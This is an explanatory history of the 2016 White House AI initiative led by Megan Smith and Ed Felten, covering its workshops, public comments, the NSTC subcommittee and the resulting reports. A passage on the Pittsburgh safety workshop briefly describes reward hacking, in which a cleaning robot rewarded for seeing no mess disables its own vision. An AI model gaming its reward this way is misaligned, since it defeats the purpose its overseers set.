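# How the U.S. Chief Technology Officer's office organized the White House AI initiative of 2016

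## The CTO's office and the announcement of May 2016

In May 2016 President Barack Obama's administration began a public study of artificial intelligence (AI). People in the field define AI differently, but the term loosely means computer systems that do things we normally think require intelligence. Over the next eight months the White House held workshops with universities, asked the public for comments, set up a group of federal agencies to follow the technology, and published three reports. The staff of the U.S. Chief Technology Officer (CTO), Megan Smith, ran the work, and one of her deputies, the computer scientist Ed Felten, led much of it.

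Smith's office had very little formal power. It could not write regulations or fund laboratories, so it had to rely on advice, invitations, and the cooperation of agencies that answered to other people.

### OSTP, the U.S. CTO and the NSTC

The CTO's office was part of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology. Congress created OSTP in 1976, three years after President Nixon abolished its predecessor. John Holdren was its director in 2016. The Congressional Research Service explained in *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2016), a background paper for members of Congress, that the director has no direct authority over federal agencies or the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget. OSTP staff help OMB write a memorandum on research priorities and comment on agencies'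 spending proposals after OMB receives them. The president, the OMB director and the Cabinet then decide on the proposals.

Money for AI research came from outside the CTO's office, mainly from bodies such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Science Foundation. Rules also came from outside the office. The Department of Transportation, for instance, was adapting regulations to self-driving cars.

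OSTP was also small, with a 2016 budget of about $5.6 million. On March 1 of that year, 117 people worked there, but only 29 were its own political or career staff. Another 85 were on loan from agencies, universities and other organizations, or held fellowships that typically last a year. This is a cheap way to get expertise, but most of the people who know a subject soon leave, which matters a good deal for an effort that starts late in a presidency.

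Obama created the CTO post shortly after taking office in 2009 and funded it through OSTP, but Holdren told Congress in 2014 that the CTO did not report to the OSTP director. Smith also held the separate rank of Assistant to the President, which generally brings better access than other White House staff have. Some policy experts had worried that splitting science and technology between two senior officials would cause conflict. There is no public sign of such conflict over AI, and Holdren and Smith signed the covering letter of the first report together.

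The office's day-to-day work is harder to determine. On its White House web page, *Office of the Chief Technology Officer*, staff argued that every policy team should include technologists, just as it should include economists and lawyers. They listed "The Future of Artificial Intelligence" as one of many areas of work, alongside data privacy, patents and radio spectrum. Felten described the office's work more bluntly in a February 2017 talk, which a local newspaper reported in *Princeton at the White House*: "Our job was to make words, to give advice, and to be instigators."

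To get agencies to act, the White House had the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science policy across the executive branch. President Clinton established it in 1993 with *Executive Order 12881*. The president chairs the council and Cabinet secretaries are members, but it rarely meets at that level. OSTP staff and lower-ranking agency officials do the work in committees and subcommittees.

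Clinton's order directed all agencies to cooperate with the NSTC, as far as the law permits, and allowed it to work through ad hoc groups. The White House could therefore add a group on AI quickly, without asking Congress. Holdren, not Smith, managed the NSTC. It gets no appropriation of its own, so agencies supply the money and lend staff, and it can recommend research budgets to OMB but cannot set them.

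### Smith and Felten

Smith became CTO in September 2014. According to her official White House biography, *Megan Smith*, she trained as a mechanical engineer and had been a vice president at Google, where she first led new business development and later served on the leadership team of Google[x], the company's laboratory for experimental projects.

Felten arrived the following year from Princeton, where he was a professor of computer science and public affairs. *The White House Names Dr. Ed Felten as Deputy U.S. Chief Technology Officer* notes that he had been the first chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. He was known for his work in computer security rather than AI, which included breaking copy protection and taking over voting machines. He had also joined a lawsuit against the National Security Agency over mass surveillance.

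The Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), the Princeton center that Felten directed, said at the outset that he would serve in the White House from June 1, 2015 to December 31, 2016. When he announced the AI initiative, he had just under eight months left, and the administration had only three weeks more than that.

### The post of May 3

Felten made the announcement in a blog post, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He promised workshops and an interagency group "to learn more about the benefits and risks" of AI. The White House used the same title for its October report. The robotics site Robohub reprinted the post the next day in *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016).

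Felten attributed the timing to a run of breakthroughs in universities and companies, which had brought momentum and investment after years of steady but slow progress on making computers better at everyday tasks. He said that AI in 2016 was still "confined to narrow, specific tasks" and nothing like the adaptable intelligence of people, but that its influence was growing.

Officials formalized that distinction five months later in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The report defines "narrow AI" as systems for specific application areas, such as playing strategic games, translating languages, driving cars or recognizing images. "General AI" is a notional future system whose behavior appears at least as intelligent as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. A program that beats every human at one game is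 therefore still narrow AI, because general AI requires breadth as well as skill.

The October report also described narrow AI as a set of separate problems that each seemed to need their own methods, and said that decades of attempts to widen narrow systems into general ones had made little progress. It forecast that general AI was at least decades away, though a footnote gave a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries away. This was a reasonable description of the systems of 2016, but it fits badly with the language models of the 2020s, where one system handles many kinds of task.

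The administration already had programs for most of the benefits in Felten's post. AI would find patterns in medical data for the Precision Medicine Initiative and the Cancer Moonshot, two of Obama's health projects. It would help teachers fit lessons to each student. It would also run drones and self-driving cars, and the cars might save thousands of lives.

Felten described two risks. The first was to jobs, since AI would create some and phase out others. The second was technical, in that AI systems can "behave in surprising ways," and people's growing reliance on them to advise on decisions and operate machinery made complex technology harder to predict and control. Felten then named privacy, security, regulation, law, and research as the areas of government with a stake in AI.

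After that came the commitments:

- OSTP would co-host four public workshops with universities and nonprofit organizations. The White House's National Economic Council would join in hosting two of them.
- The workshops would feed into a public report later in the year.
- A new NSTC Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence would meet for the first time the following week, to follow advances in the field and help coordinate federal activity.
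- "Between now and the end of the Administration," that same group would work to increase the use of AI in government services, perhaps through pilot projects in agencies.

Felten said the most about the last of these, singling out parts of government that are not traditionally technical, including social welfare, criminal justice, mental health and the environment.

The fourth commitment fits a little awkwardly with the rest. The post's opening summary described a group that would learn about AI's benefits and risks, but further down, the group also had the job of getting agencies to use more AI. These two jobs can go together, since an agency that runs a pilot learns something about what goes wrong. But in criminal justice and social welfare, a bad automated decision does serious harm to a person, and the post didn't explain what the group would do if its two jobs conflicted. The post also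 offered no new money or rules, as one would expect given its source.

The press treated the announcement more as a sign of AI's standing than as a policy. In Fortune's *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence*, Barb Darrow (2016) remarked that a series of White House workshops is the surest sign that a topic has become important. FedScoop's *White House studying benefits and risks of AI* paired the news with a warning that DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, had given the week before. She had said that the best image-recognition systems beat most people on average, but that when they erred they were wrong "in ways that no human would ever be wrong."

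### Where the idea came from

Felten gave the fullest account of the motives after he returned to Princeton, in the university's interview *Returning from Washington, Felten seeks dialogue between technology and policy* (2017). Companies like Google and IBM were calling AI the most important subject they worked on. Researchers were reporting that machines could now do things, such as recognizing images, that had seemed far in the future 15 or 20 years before. And people including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had been warning publicly that humanity might one day build a machine of superhuman intelligence and lose control of its destiny.

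The May post includes the first two of these motives but not the third, although one of the four workshops was to be about safety and control. Felten may have left the third out for reasons of tone, or because he already held the view, which the National Science and Technology Council wrote down that October, that fears about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. Still, Felten said that public talk about superintelligence was part of what "motivates government taking a look."

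Who proposed the initiative remains undocumented. Felten told the Princeton University interviewer that "the administration" had started it, and spoke of people reading and hearing things and of "an institutional sense that we need to look into this." Terah Lyons, a policy adviser to Smith who worked closely with Felten on AI, said in a 2018 podcast from the accounting firm EY that Obama took a personal interest in the work. The Skoll Foundation's biographical note *Terah Lyons* credits her with having "helped establish and direct" the initiative. These accounts suggest that Obama's interest and Lyons's work began close to the start, but neither identifies who proposed it. Anyone who wants to trace the origin further might start with the interview Felten gave to the podcast Voices of VR at the first workshop, in Seattle, about how the workshops came about.

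The origins of the subject matter are better documented. Holdren and Smith wrote in the October report's covering letter that it built on three earlier administration reports about "big data," the analysis of very large collections of information. Two came out in May 2014, one from the White House and one from the president's council of outside science advisers. The third, on algorithms and civil rights, came out in May 2016, the same month as Felten's post. The 2014 reports already raised concerns about fairness and accountability when software makes decisions about people. The White House had thus been studying part of the AI question for two years, and its seemingly sudden interest in 2016 was partly a renaming and broadening of that work.

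Some of it was new, though. In the February 2017 talk, Felten said that self-driving cars had never come up during Obama's first term but had become pressing by the end of his second.

### Starting with eight months left

Obama's term would end on January 20, 2017. The White House could open a public conversation about AI in May 2016 and hope to finish something before then, or leave the subject to whoever won the November election. Neither Felten nor Lyons described a debate about this choice in the interviews cited here, so the considerations below are a reconstruction.

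One could easily argue for waiting. Eight months is enough time to hold meetings and write a report, but very little time for an agency to design a pilot project, find the money, run it and learn from it. A new president has no duty to continue a predecessor's initiative and may prefer not to. Most of the staff would leave. The Congressional Research Service paper records a similar complaint from science policy specialists, who wanted more career staff at OSTP so that knowledge would carry over from one administration to the next.

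Later events confirmed some of this. By April 2017 the AI reports were no longer on the main White House website, though readers could still find them elsewhere. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, from July 2025, Kratsios, OSTP director in Donald Trump's second term, traced that administration's AI plan to Trump's first term and an executive order of February 2019. A political appointee has good reason to start the story with his own side, so this is weak evidence about the 2016 work's influence, but it does show that an initiative started late in an administration can't count on much credit.

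But the same facts about staffing were also a reason to start. In May 2016 the White House had a computer scientist with government experience, a CTO with direct access to the president, and apparently a president who was interested. If the White House did nothing, that combination would be gone by January, and nobody could say when another would form. The next one was slow to form. In March 2017, Lyons pointed out in Nextgov's *This is the Job-Killer the Trump Team Should Worry About* that the new administration had yet to appoint an OSTP director, a CTO or a chair of the Council of Economic Advisers.

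The initiative was also easy to try, because workshops with university co-hosts, a report and an NSTC subcommittee needed no act of Congress and no new appropriation. Work that ends with an administration can also be written for the next one. Lyons told Nextgov that the White House had meant its December report on AI and the economy as "a sort of layup to this incoming administration," an easy shot set up for someone else to take. Lyons was talking only about the December report, which grew out of what the staff learned along the way, so the remark is weak evidence that the May launch had the same purpose.

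The decision to start looks right on balance, mainly because so little was at stake if the initiative failed. Its weakness was the promise about government services, which had the same deadline as the workshops and the report but needed far more time. Placing that work under the NSTC helped somewhat, because the council had already outlasted two presidents and a subcommittee there had at least a chance of outlasting a third.

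## Who did what: Smith, Felten, their staff and the interagency subcommittee

Felten wrote the May announcement and then ran the initiative from day to day. "I was the quarterback for that," he told Princeton University. He described the job as holding public workshops, briefing officials in the White House and across the government, setting up an interagency group, and producing the reports. This fits the October report, in which the National Science and Technology Council listed him as co-chair of its Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence (the AI subcommittee).

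Felten thought AI had probably taken more of his time than anything else, but he also worked on the government's response to the theft of its personnel records and on federal policy for self-driving cars. According to *Princeton at the White House*, he shared a tiny office with six other people. The staff split the work by expertise, and sometimes by who was free. Felten said there were no "hard and fast lines on who did what," so a detailed chart of duties in the CTO's office would be partly wrong.

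Terah Lyons, Smith's policy adviser, was the AI subcommittee's executive secretary. People with that title usually arrange meetings and follow up on what members agreed to do, but Lyons did more. In June, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) listed her as the addressee for public comments sent by fax or mail. In September, Felten and Lyons (2016) announced the release of the responses. Nextgov also described her as a co-author of the economics report. She seems to have been the initiative's second manager, although no document gives her that title.

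Smith's role is harder to establish. Felten reported to her, and she reported to the president. She and Holdren signed the October report's cover letter, and in December they signed the economics report's letter with three other officials. Her signatures show that she approved the reports and was willing to defend them, but not that she drafted any part of them. She isn't on the published lists of the AI subcommittee's officers.

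Smith was most likely the sponsor, who supplied the staff and the access to the president and left Felten to run the project. This is an inference from their titles, and it may understate her role, because senior officials do much of their work in conversations that leave no written record.

As a deputy, Felten answered to Smith, but the subcommittee he co-chaired belonged to the NSTC, which Holdren managed. That is probably why Smith and Holdren both signed the October report.

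### How the AI subcommittee worked

The other co-chair, Michael Garris, was a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. He had worked on neural networks in the late 1980s, just before interest in them collapsed. His 2017 slides, *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, give the clearest description of how the subcommittee worked.

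The AI subcommittee reported to the Committee on Technology of the National Science and Technology Council. The council is part of the Executive Office of the President, which consists of the president's own staff offices. The committee reviewed the October report and concurred with its contents before it came out.

The charter ran from May 6, 2016, three days after Felten's post, to July 31, 2017. It gave the subcommittee seven functions:

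- advise the Committee on Technology, the NSTC and the Executive Office of the President on federal AI efforts;
- coordinate the use of AI in the government's own operations;
- support and advise NITRD, the program that coordinates agencies' research on networking and information technology, in its work on federally funded research;
- help agencies work together on policy issues, research, testing, standards, education, training, privacy and outreach;
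- make sure that AI had a place in federal efforts to diversify the science and engineering workforce;
- publish a strategic plan for unclassified AI research, in consultation with NITRD;
- report to federal officials on unclassified uses of AI across the government and on developments in the private sector.

Nearly everything on the list is advising, coordinating or reporting. The strategic plan is the only product an outsider could check for, and no item allowed the subcommittee to spend money or give agencies orders.

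The end date was sensible because it gave the subcommittee about six months under the next president, enough time for new officials to learn about it and decide whether to keep it.

Twenty departments and agencies and seven White House offices had seats on the subcommittee. Besides obvious choices such as the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Defense Department and NASA, the members included the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Social Security Administration.

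The subcommittee's broad membership follows from the promise in the May post of more AI in parts of government that are not traditionally technical. According to Garris's slides, the social service agencies were attractive because they have large effects on society, a lot of data and hard problems, but small research budgets and little technical expertise. A group of research agencies alone would have left them out. But with such a broad membership, the members had little in common. An intelligence agency can't say much about its own systems in front of the Education Department, which may be one reason the charter limited both the plan and the reporting duty to unclassified work.

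The October report gave the subcommittee the added duties of building a network of people working with AI across agencies, keeping senior officials informed of milestones in the field, and helping to start a study of the AI workforce. The subcommittee had developed the report, so in effect it assigned itself this work, most of which was to be done after its White House co-chair had left.

### Handing the research plan to NITRD

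Under its charter, the AI subcommittee was to publish a research plan in consultation with NITRD. On June 15, 2016, less than six weeks after the charter took effect, the subcommittee instead directed NITRD to write the plan.

*The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016) says in its executive summary that the AI subcommittee "directed" NITRD to prepare the plan. In the covering letter, NITRD's two co-chairs, Bryan Biegel and James Kurose, wrote that NITRD had acted "at the request of" the AI subcommittee. Their wording is probably more accurate, because NITRD was also an NSTC subcommittee under the Committee on Technology and so ranked equally with the AI subcommittee. NITRD was also much older, and had its own coordination office and duties set by several acts of Congress.

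The AI subcommittee asked that the plan set clear research priorities, steer federal money toward areas where industry was unlikely to invest, and address the supply of trained researchers.

NITRD then formed a task force led by Lynne Parker, who ran the NSF division that funds research on intelligent systems, and Jason Matheny, director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the intelligence agencies. Its members included people from the National Institutes of Health, NASA, the Energy Department and DARPA. Gregory Shannon was the only member from OSTP. Garris served on both the task force and the AI subcommittee, so he could carry information between them.

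The task force wrote the plan between June and September. It drew on the public comments and on data that OMB requested from every agency with information technology research. Garris listed 16 agencies and offices that gave input or approval, including the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency.

The plan has seven strategies. Four are areas of research:

- long-term work that might not pay off for years;
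- ways for people and AI systems to work together;
- the ethical, legal and social effects of AI;
- the safety and security of AI systems.

Two more concern shared tools, one covering public datasets and testing environments and the other covering standards and benchmarks. The last is to find out how many AI researchers the country needs, because no official workforce data existed.

The plan rests on the standard economic case for public research. The task force assumed that industry would keep investing in AI but would neglect work whose benefits a company can't keep for itself. The federal government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the task force wanted agencies to coordinate that spending better.

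To show how a benchmark can advance a field, the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan cited a NIST program on searching text, which began in 1992 and had attracted more than 250 groups. The plan also suggested that agencies write AI standards into their purchasing requirements, which would give companies a commercial reason to adopt them.

The plan ends by recommending that agencies work through NITRD on a framework for carrying out the first six strategies, and that NITRD study the research workforce. As part of the first recommendation, NITRD should consider setting up a working group on AI, because none of its existing groups was responsible for coordinating agencies' AI research.

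Biegel and Kurose acknowledged that the plan did not "define specific research agendas for individual Federal agencies," and that agencies would go on following their own missions and budgets. It is more a shared list of priorities than an ordinary plan, because it identifies what is worth funding but not who will pay for it. The National Science and Technology Council doesn't control the agencies' money, so it could hardly have published anything stronger.

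### Keeping the economics report in the White House

In October the AI subcommittee recommended that the Executive Office of the President publish a further study of automation by the end of the year, and that study, the December report on jobs, came out ten weeks later.

The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) was the work of staff from five White House offices: OSTP, OMB, the National Economic Council, the Domestic Policy Council and the Council of Economic Advisers. The heads of the three councils signed the covering letter with Holdren and Smith. The Labor Department had a seat on the AI subcommittee but was not credited with the report.

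No public account explains this choice, but the reason may be the report's subject. A report that recommends changes to unemployment insurance and taxes is a statement of the president's economic policy, which is the kind of document the White House councils exist to write. A research plan, by contrast, needs the consent of the agencies that fund research. The team also had only until January, and five offices in the same complex can agree on a text much faster than 20 agencies can.

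The CTO's office may have kept a large role in the work. Garris credited the report simply to OSTP. An embargoed copy contains a leftover link to a folder labeled "Economy report," in what appears to be the CTO's section of OSTP's shared files. The link shows at most where someone stored a draft, but together with Nextgov's description of Lyons as a co-author, it suggests that Smith's staff did more than comment on other people's text.

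### What the NSTC route gained and what it cost

If Felten and Lyons had written everything themselves, they would have finished sooner and could have been blunter, but the result would have been the opinion of a few temporary advisers. An agency that disliked it could have waited until the administration changed in January 2017 and then ignored it.

Through the NSTC, an office with a handful of people working on AI got specialists from across the government to draft a research plan without new money. The NSTC also gave the office the agencies' approval in advance.

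In return, the agencies kept control of everything that mattered to them. Biegel and Kurose's disclaimer about budgets is the clearest example. The October report's recommendations to agencies are worded as things they "should" do or explore, and an agency that did nothing would face no penalty. This was probably the best deal the CTO's office could get, and I expect any similar office would get about the same one.

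Another weakness of the design was that its White House leaders would leave together. Most of the CTO's staff served short stints, so even an Obama ally would have had to replace many of them as the next president, and the disruption was greater under Donald Trump.

### What survived the change of president

The group continued after the administration ended. In 2017 Garris was still co-chair, now with Daniel Oates, a foreign affairs officer at the State Department. Garris's slides from that year still listed OSTP as a co-chairing office but named no one from it to replace Felten. The slide on the group's research work listed carrying out the 2016 plan first.

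The charter expired that July, and it is unclear whether the subcommittee met over the following year. In May 2018 the Trump White House created a more senior body, the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Defense One's *Here's What the White House's AI Committee Will Focus On* reported that the committee, at its first meeting in June, made the AI subcommittee its arm for operations and implementation. Defense One described this as establishing the subcommittee, although one with the same name had existed since 2016.

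The new committee's members included the directors of NSF, DARPA and IARPA, and undersecretaries from Commerce, Defense and Energy. They controlled research budgets, so they could act on what they agreed, which had been a problem for the old group. But the committee's charter from the National Science and Technology Council was mainly about research and development. It reserved no seats for Social Security, Labor, Education or Justice, so the idea of getting AI into social services no longer had assured representation at the top level, though the co-chairs could add departments as needed.

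The research plan did much better. In 2018 NITRD got the AI working group that the plan had suggested, and by November the group was drafting a new edition, according to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018). Several of the same people were involved:

- Kurose, who had co-signed the plan's covering letter, was OSTP's assistant director for AI by June 2018 and helped lead the AI subcommittee.
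- Matheny sat on the Select Committee as IARPA's director.
- Parker moved to OSTP and worked on the update there, as Global Government Forum's *US national AI strategy rethink slated for spring 2019* (2018) reported.

The 2019 edition had eight strategies instead of seven. The government-relations firm Lewis-Burke Associates, in *Trump Administration Publishes Updates to National AI R&D Strategy*, called it a modified version of the original.

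The worry about departing staff was only half right. Felten and Lyons left, and the work that depended on the White House stalled or shrank, but the agency staff stayed and kept the plan they had written. The plan was also easier to keep because either party can readily support research funding in the name of American leadership. A plan for AI in welfare offices might have faded no matter who wrote it. Still, anyone starting a similar effort late in a presidency would do well to let permanent agencies write the parts meant to last.

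### The CTO post and AI coordination in 2025 and 2026

The post of U.S. CTO has been less durable than the research plan. Michael Kratsios held it in Trump's first term, and it was then vacant throughout Joe Biden's presidency, according to policy news from the American Institute of Physics. The Senate confirmed Ethan Klein as the fifth CTO in December 2025, after a gap of nearly five years, according to Nextgov's *Senate confirms Ethan Klein to be fifth US CTO* (2025).

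Klein is also an associate director of OSTP, which Kratsios now directs. Smith did not answer to OSTP's director, so the chief technology officer's job appears to have moved down a level. The job covers AI, quantum technology, nuclear energy and biotechnology, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Ethan Klein*.

The lead on AI has since moved elsewhere. In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI (Duster 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In 2016 Clayton's office was one of 20 ordinary agency members of the interagency subcommittee.

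The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Felten's group had a similar first task and took a little over five months to produce its first report. The members of Clayton's group have far more power to act on their findings, which was the main thing the 2016 subcommittee lacked.

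The White House still relies on the Commerce Department for technical knowledge. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at an independent Commerce center for AI safety had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Garris also worked for Commerce while helping to run a White House project, but he did so under a charter, and the October report listed his name and employer at the front.

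## Workshops, public comments and the reports

In his May post, Felten promised four public workshops. The CTO's office held five in just over six weeks, starting three weeks after the announcement. OSTP co-hosted all of them.

| Date (2016) | City | Subject | Other hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 24 | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| June 7 | Washington | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Computing Community Consortium |
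| June 23 | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society | Stanford University |
| June 28 | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| July 7 | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council, New York University |

The added workshop took place in Palo Alto at the Global Entrepreneurship Summit. OSTP still referred to four workshops in a notice published four days later.

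More than 2,000 people attended the workshops in person, according to the National Science and Technology Council, and over 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. Government staff also attended the meetings or conference sessions that the outside hosts ran alongside each workshop.

Sharing the work made sense for an office with little money, since universities already have rooms, speakers and an audience. But the outside hosts were all universities or research associations, with no labor unions, consumer groups or civil rights organizations among them. AI researchers usually want more funding for their field, and officials heard calls for more federal research money throughout, though business leaders and economists also made them. In New York, Jason Furman, chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said his biggest worry about AI was that there wasn't enough of it.

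The hosts still allowed criticism. Speakers at the workshops often cited ProPublica's evidence of racial bias in a commercial tool that some judges use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. One speaker compared relying on AI to relying on a government agency. We let agencies make decisions because they have expertise, but we also limit their authority and require due process and openness. Some speakers wanted similar principles for decisions by machines.

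The Pittsburgh workshop covered safety in the most technical detail. Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, argued that because AI algorithms are so opaque, the best protection is to list the possible bad outcomes and write specialized tests for each. Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, also spoke. He was the first author of a new paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," which used a cleaning robot to illustrate five ways a system can go wrong. For instance, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. The October report quotes all five.

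### The request for information

On June 27 OSTP asked the public for written comments. The Office of Science and Technology Policy listed eleven topics, and the first four were the subjects of the workshops it had originally planned. The next six dealt with research and how to support it:

- the most pressing questions in AI research;
- the most important gaps in that research;
- scientific training, and how universities could keep their faculty;
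- ways to encourage research across disciplines;
- datasets that would speed up AI development;
- "market shaping," such as prizes or advance promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet.

The last topic was anything else OSTP should consider.

People had until July 22 to respond, and OSTP would not consider answers longer than 2,000 words. OSTP asked respondents to leave out confidential business information because it might post their answers unedited. This kept the process open but prevented companies from using it to tell the government about unreleased systems.

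OSTP received 161 responses. At the limit of 2,000 words each, they total at most 322,000 words, which a few people can read in a couple of weeks. Somewhat fewer people took part. In the collected responses, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), one person wrote numbers 5 through 7, and numbers 12 and 13 are identical. Some responses are jokes. One respondent's entire advice was to "Use Clarke's three laws!", which probably meant Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Another, who signed as a concerned truck driver, warned that AI research would automate one of the country's most common jobs.

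The organizations that responded disagreed about how much the government should do. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote on the last day of the comment period that government must prepare quickly because AI would spread fast. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University argued for patience and for "permissionless innovation," the freedom to build new technology without asking first. Both outside hosts of the Washington workshop, AAAI and the Computing Community Consortium, also sent comments (Wright, 2016, *The Future of AI*), so the workshops and the comments were not fully independent sources of opinion.

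### A calendar of 162 days

The main dates were as follows, counting from Felten's post.

| Day | Date (2016) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | May 3 | Felten announces the initiative |
| 21 | May 24 | First workshop |
| 55 | June 27 | OSTP requests comments |
| 65 | July 7 | Last workshop |
| 80 | July 22 | Comment period ends |
| 126 | September 6 | OSTP publishes the responses |
| 162 | October 12 | The White House publishes the October report |

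The public had 25 days to comment, and the staff had 82 days between the deadline and publication. According to Garris, the writers drafted the report from May to September, so they started before OSTP had asked for comments. This was not a problem in itself, since much of the report explains what machine learning is and what agencies were already doing, which did not require public comments.

OSTP published the request for information later than it needed to. Three of the five workshops were over by then, so the comments could not affect their speakers or topics. If OSTP had published the request with the May announcement, people would have had 80 days to comment, with no delay to the report. Writing the questions takes some time, but four of the eleven were already settled in May.

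OSTP handled publication better, releasing the responses five weeks before the report, in one format for people and another for computers, so anyone could check the government's account of them (Felten and Lyons, 2016). Felten and Lyons also announced a White House event on AI at a conference in October, which may have given the staff a deadline.

NITRD collected public comments in 2018 to update the research plan. When the second Trump administration asked for views on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, NITRD posted 10,068 responses, more than 60 times as many as in 2016. A handful of people can't read that many closely, so anyone who copies the 2016 process today should decide beforehand how to sort the responses.

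### What the comments changed

The October report uses the comments in three places, including a passage on diversity in the AI workforce and a footnote on autonomous weapons that cites the comments from Human Rights Watch and the AI company DeepMind.

The National Science and Technology Council wrote in its report that the "general consensus" of commenters was against broad regulation of AI research or practice at that time, and that they wanted agencies to adapt existing rules instead. The footnote for this claim cites a post by Felten and Lyons, not a count of responses.

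Judging by the responses discussed here, the claim of a consensus against broad regulation is roughly fair. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worries about AI escaping human control, recommended against it. Several commenters wanted narrower rules, which are compatible with that consensus. AAAI suggested that the government consider whether to limit the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could still oversee them. Chris Nicholson of the software company Skymind wanted mandatory transparency for algorithms in courts and policing. But one member of the public did ask for broad regulation, in the form of a law putting all AI technology in the public domain.

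The comments probably assured officials that their existing approach had support, rather than giving them a new one. The report's main example of adapting regulation, the Federal Aviation Administration's new rule for small drones, took effect on August 29, and agencies need more than a month to write such a rule.

Much more of the report can be traced to the workshops than to the public comments, including Moore's advice on testing, the examples of AI in wildlife conservation and the milestones for general AI. The workshops seem to have supplied most of the new ideas, while the comments mainly provided a public record and some political cover. The comments may also have influenced the report in ways the drafters didn't credit.

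### The 23 recommendations

The October report made 23 recommendations, only one of which had a deadline. Nineteen were for the federal government, and four were mainly for others, such as universities and industry.

The subcommittee advised agencies regulating products that use AI to consider the risks that AI reduces as well as those it adds. Agencies should ask whether existing rules already cover those risks, and adapt the rules if they don't. If a new rule would raise costs or slow useful innovation, they should look for a less burdensome version that protects safety and fairness just as well.

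The drone rule, for example, allowed commercial flights of drones under 55 pounds, but only by day, at 400 feet or lower, within the operator's sight and not over people. The agency planned to relax these limits as evidence of safety accumulated. Regulators need data and technical expertise to do this, so the subcommittee also recommended that more transportation safety data be shared and that regulatory agencies have more senior technical experts.

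This approach is sensible when AI goes into a product that an agency already regulates, but it is much less helpful for a general-purpose system that gives medical advice, writes software and tutors children, because no single agency is responsible for such a system.

In the best-known academic criticism, *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (2017), Cath, Wachter and colleagues compared the October report with reports from committees of the European Parliament and the British House of Commons. They praised the workshops and the request for information, and called the American report the only one with a detailed research strategy behind it. But they thought it relied too much on companies to decide what good AI is and tried to fit AI into existing rules that didn't suit it. They also found no long-term vision of the society that AI should serve.

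The European committee had proposed a new agency for robotics and AI, and the British one a standing commission, but the Americans proposed no new body of this kind. The White House could not have created a regulator without Congress, and it had only three months left, but it could have recommended one. The criticism of existing rules looks stronger now than in 2017, since general-purpose systems have become common. The call for a comprehensive vision is less persuasive, because a vision that 20 agencies could agree on in five months would probably have been too vague to use.

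The subcommittee was more demanding about the government's own use of AI. It recommended that agencies test systems for accuracy and fairness before relying on them for important decisions about people. It also recommended that agencies review the terms of grants to state and local governments, so that any such system bought with federal money would be sufficiently transparent and supported by evidence. Grant terms are one of the few enforceable tools in the report, because a state must accept them to get the money.

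The report uses an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt to show why good intentions are not enough here. Suppose a company trains a program to detect fake names. Fake names are often unusual, so the program learns to treat any first name that appears only once in the data as more likely to be fake. It will then flag members of a small ethnic group with distinctive names more often, even though nobody meant to discriminate and the data represents the population accurately.

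Cath and colleagues objected that the report favored transparency without recommending specific ways to achieve it, and did not say who would decide whether a dataset is unbiased. They also worried that emphasizing ethics training could shift responsibility from government to companies and citizens. There is some truth in this, since the report addresses its closing demand that AI systems be governable, open and understandable to "practitioners." The privacy group EPIC highlighted that demand in its notice, *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

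Most of the other recommendations were to expand what the government was already doing in basic research, public data, international talks and cybersecurity. One was for a single government-wide policy on autonomous weapons, consistent with international humanitarian law. Another was about agencies with little capacity to try AI. The National Institutes of Health had more than $30 billion a year for research and the Labor Department had $14 million, so the subcommittee suggested exploring new research organizations modeled on DARPA. This suggestion was the closest thing in the report to a plan for the May promise about government services.

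### Superintelligence and the search for milestones

The report's most debatable judgment is that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy." The Committee on Technology, the subcommittee's parent body, reasoned that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It also thought the best preparation for extreme risks was to work on AI's existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding research on more capable systems and how to manage them.

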